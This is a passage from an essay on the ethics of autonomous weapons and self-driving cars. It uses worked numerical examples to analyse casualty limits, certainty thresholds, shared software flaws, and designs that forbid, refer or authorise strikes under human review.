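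Coeckelbergh's *Should we ban fully autonomous weapons?* (2018) separates the argument that machines lack the abilities moral judgment requires from the argument that nothing is at stake for a machine, which cannot suffer or have its own life threatened. Better sensors and software could weaken the first, including most of what Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012, but would not affect the second or Asaro's argument about authority. These last two arguments therefore have to hold even when the machine would kill fewer civilians, which makes them more durable but harder to accept.

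*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that the major powers were never going to accept a ban, and that the concept of meaningful human control is muddled. Governments may well refuse a ban, but that doesn't answer Asaro's claim, which is about what they ought to do.

### A target that loses its value

Suppose that one morning superiors set a limit of ten civilian casualties for a strike on an enemy commander because he is organising an attack for that evening. At noon his own side relieves him of his post. He is still an enemy soldier and a lawful target, but killing him would now achieve little, and eight civilian casualties would probably be excessive. A weapon programmed with the limit of ten would still attack.

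Programmers could make the limit depend on the target's current importance, but then somebody has to keep sending the weapon updates. A simpler remedy is to make the limit expire. If there is a 2 percent chance each hour that the target loses most of its value, a limit that is two hours old will be out of date about 4 percent of the time, and one that is two days old about 62 percent of the time. Renewing the limit every two hours makes more work for the staff, but it forces them to reconsider whether the target still justifies it.

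An officer who had not heard the news would order the same strike. But an officer can hear it in ways nobody planned for, such as a remark from a colleague who has been listening to enemy radio, while a weapon can use only the kinds of information its designers connected to it.

### A school bus on the road

A commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a convoy of military trucks on a country road between noon and two o'clock, with a limit of five civilian casualties. A school bus carrying 30 children turns onto the road behind the last truck. If the weapon recognises the bus, the rule is easy to apply because 30 is more than five. The weapon does not attack, and it may follow the limit more reliably than a tired operator would.

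If only four children are on the bus, the rule allows the attack. Most people would wait a minute for the bus to turn off, and the law requires attackers to take such precautions when they can. A programmer could add an instruction to wait if the expected harm is likely to fall soon. She would have to specify how long the weapon should wait and how much risk of losing the convoy is acceptable. She could not put a school bus above every military aim, because the enemy would then learn to drive behind one. Each of these settings is another tradeoff fixed in advance, but they are ordinary engineering choices, and an imperfect instruction to wait would be better than none.

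The case is worse if the weapon cannot recognise a bus at all and the commander relied on the road being empty at that hour. Then the number five has no effect. MacIntosh describes the objection that a person should make the decision at the last moment when anyone could reconsider, just before the weapon kills. Here that person could save four children, provided that someone is watching, recognises the bus and is still connected to the weapon. The American directive on autonomous weapons that Schmitt and Thurnher cite addresses a related problem. It requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator for further instructions if it cannot finish its engagement in the time the commander intended.

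### A pedestrian whom the sensors misread

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg kept changing its classification of her, and no choice of weights in a tradeoff rule would have corrected this. But engineers also write rules for how a car acts under uncertainty, and they can write those well or badly.

Suppose a car's sensors give a 60 percent chance that a shape in the road is a plastic sheet and a 40 percent chance that it is a person. If the planning software acts on the more likely answer, it treats the shape as a sheet and drives on. If it uses both probabilities and assigns hitting a person a severity of 0.6, the expected harm of driving on is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Hard braking might have an expected harm to the passenger of 0.01, so the car brakes. If the chance of a person were 1 percent, the expected harm of driving on would be 0.006, and the same software would drive on. A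 car that never took such a chance would brake for every plastic bag, and some drivers behind would run into it.

The certainty threshold in the ethical governor fixes the same kind of tradeoff. If the robot may attack when it is 95 percent sure that a target is a combatant, and its estimates are accurate, then 200 attacks at exactly that level of certainty would kill ten civilians. A casualty estimate would include none of the ten, because it counts bystanders and not the target. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would reduce the ten to two but let more combatants escape. A soldier at a checkpoint also acts on some level of certainty but could not say what it is.

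### One rule and thousands of events

Cars with the same software all make the same mistakes, while human drivers make different ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 driving emergencies a year. Human drivers make a fatal mistake in 1 percent of them, independently of each other, so about 100 people die in an average year, and between about 80 and 120 die in 19 years out of 20. Software would normally make a fatal mistake in 0.2 percent of emergencies, causing 20 deaths. But there is a one in ten chance that it contains a serious flaw, which would kill another 500 people over a year if nobody corrected it.

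| | Deaths without the flaw | Deaths with the flaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | Does not apply | 100 |
| Software, flaw uncorrected for a year | 20 | 520 | 70 |
| Software, flaw corrected after a month | 20 | About 62 | About 24 |

The software is safer on average even if nobody notices the flaw for a year, but it has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that human drivers would never produce. If engineers find and correct the flaw within a month, even the bad year is safer than an ordinary year with human drivers. The argument for a shared rule therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody discovers that the rule is wrong.

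Engineers can read a written rule and run it through thousands of simulated emergencies, so they can look for flaws before anybody dies. Nobody can make an officer decide on the same strike 3,000 times with small variations. A flaw that shows up in 5 percent of emergencies, like the one in the example, would be obvious in almost any realistic test. The dangerous flaws are in situations that the simulator leaves out, and a team that overlooked a situation when writing the rule may overlook it again when writing the test. Engineers can't read a learned policy as they can a written rule, so they have to rely on tests alone.

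Crash rules in automated cars are well suited to correction because crashes happen in public, police and insurers record them, and a manufacturer can send new software to the whole fleet. In war, the people who could report an error are often dead or on the other side, and the Pentagon stopped funding the database that would have collected their reports. If refugees double the population of a city, every casualty estimate based on the old population table is half what it should be, and the staff may not find out for months. A flaw may also do more damage the longer it lasts, as fighters learn to exploit it.

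Human errors in war are also less scattered than this comparison assumes. Everyone who reviewed the school in Minab depended on the same outdated record. Officers share training, doctrine and pressure from above, and an order that loosens the rules changes all their decisions at once. A written limit at least gives investigators a number to compare with the results later. In Hyman's description of the governor, a message would also go back to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Such records would also help show how many strikes a limit prevents.

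### Limits that forbid, refer or authorise

Designers also have to decide what happens above and below a limit. They can forbid strikes above it and still require a person to decide on each strike below it. They can require strikes above it to be referred to a superior, as with the American cut-off values. Or they can authorise strikes below it without anyone considering the particular case.

Suppose officers or machines propose 100 strikes under a limit of ten. Seventy strikes have estimates of ten or less, and seven of those strikes would be excessive, like the one on the off-duty clerk. The other thirty have higher estimates, and ten of them would be justified, like the strike on the rocket crew. Officers who review the lower group catch five of the seven excessive strikes, and superiors correctly judge every case they receive.

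| What the limit does | Excessive strikes that go ahead | Justified strikes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids above ten, and an officer decides below | 2 | 10 |
| Refers above ten to a superior, and an officer decides below | 2 | 0 |
| Authorises up to ten and forbids above | 7 | 10 |
| Authorises up to ten and refers above ten to a superior | 7 | 0 |

A referring limit does best here because the example assumes that people have time and judge well. If officers spend 20 seconds on each case and catch nothing, all four designs let the seven excessive strikes go ahead. If superiors approve everything, as General Austin reportedly did, the referring limit lets through another 20 excessive strikes from the upper group, and a forbidding limit would protect civilians better. But because a forbidding limit blocks the ten strikes, somebody in the crowded town may die when the rocket crew fires.

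A rule that can only forbid strikes suits weapons because an army can nearly always hold fire. The army could let its software stop a strike but never approve one. A false alarm would then make the army miss a target or strike it later, while a missed warning would leave the decision with the officer, as it would have been without the software. The danger is that officers come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. Palantir's function that searches for reasons to disqualify a target is close to this design.

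A car cannot rely on limits of this kind in the last second before a crash, because the passenger has no time to answer and forbidding every harmful movement would leave the car no permitted movement. The planner therefore has to choose a movement using its weights. Regulators can still forbid particular movements, as Regulation 157 does with unsafe swerves, because the car can still brake.

Operators of some weapons face a similar shortage of time. Warships of many navies carry rapid-firing guns that destroy incoming missiles and aircraft. An operator normally chooses the targets but can switch to an automatic mode when too many arrive at once, and can stop the gun at any moment. Switching to automatic authorises the gun in advance to fire at anything around the ship that meets certain criteria, for a few minutes. Few critics object when the targets are missiles, which have nobody on board.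 Aircraft are more contentious because the gun could fire on an airliner that met the criteria, repeating the *Vincennes* disaster with even less time for anyone to notice the mistake.
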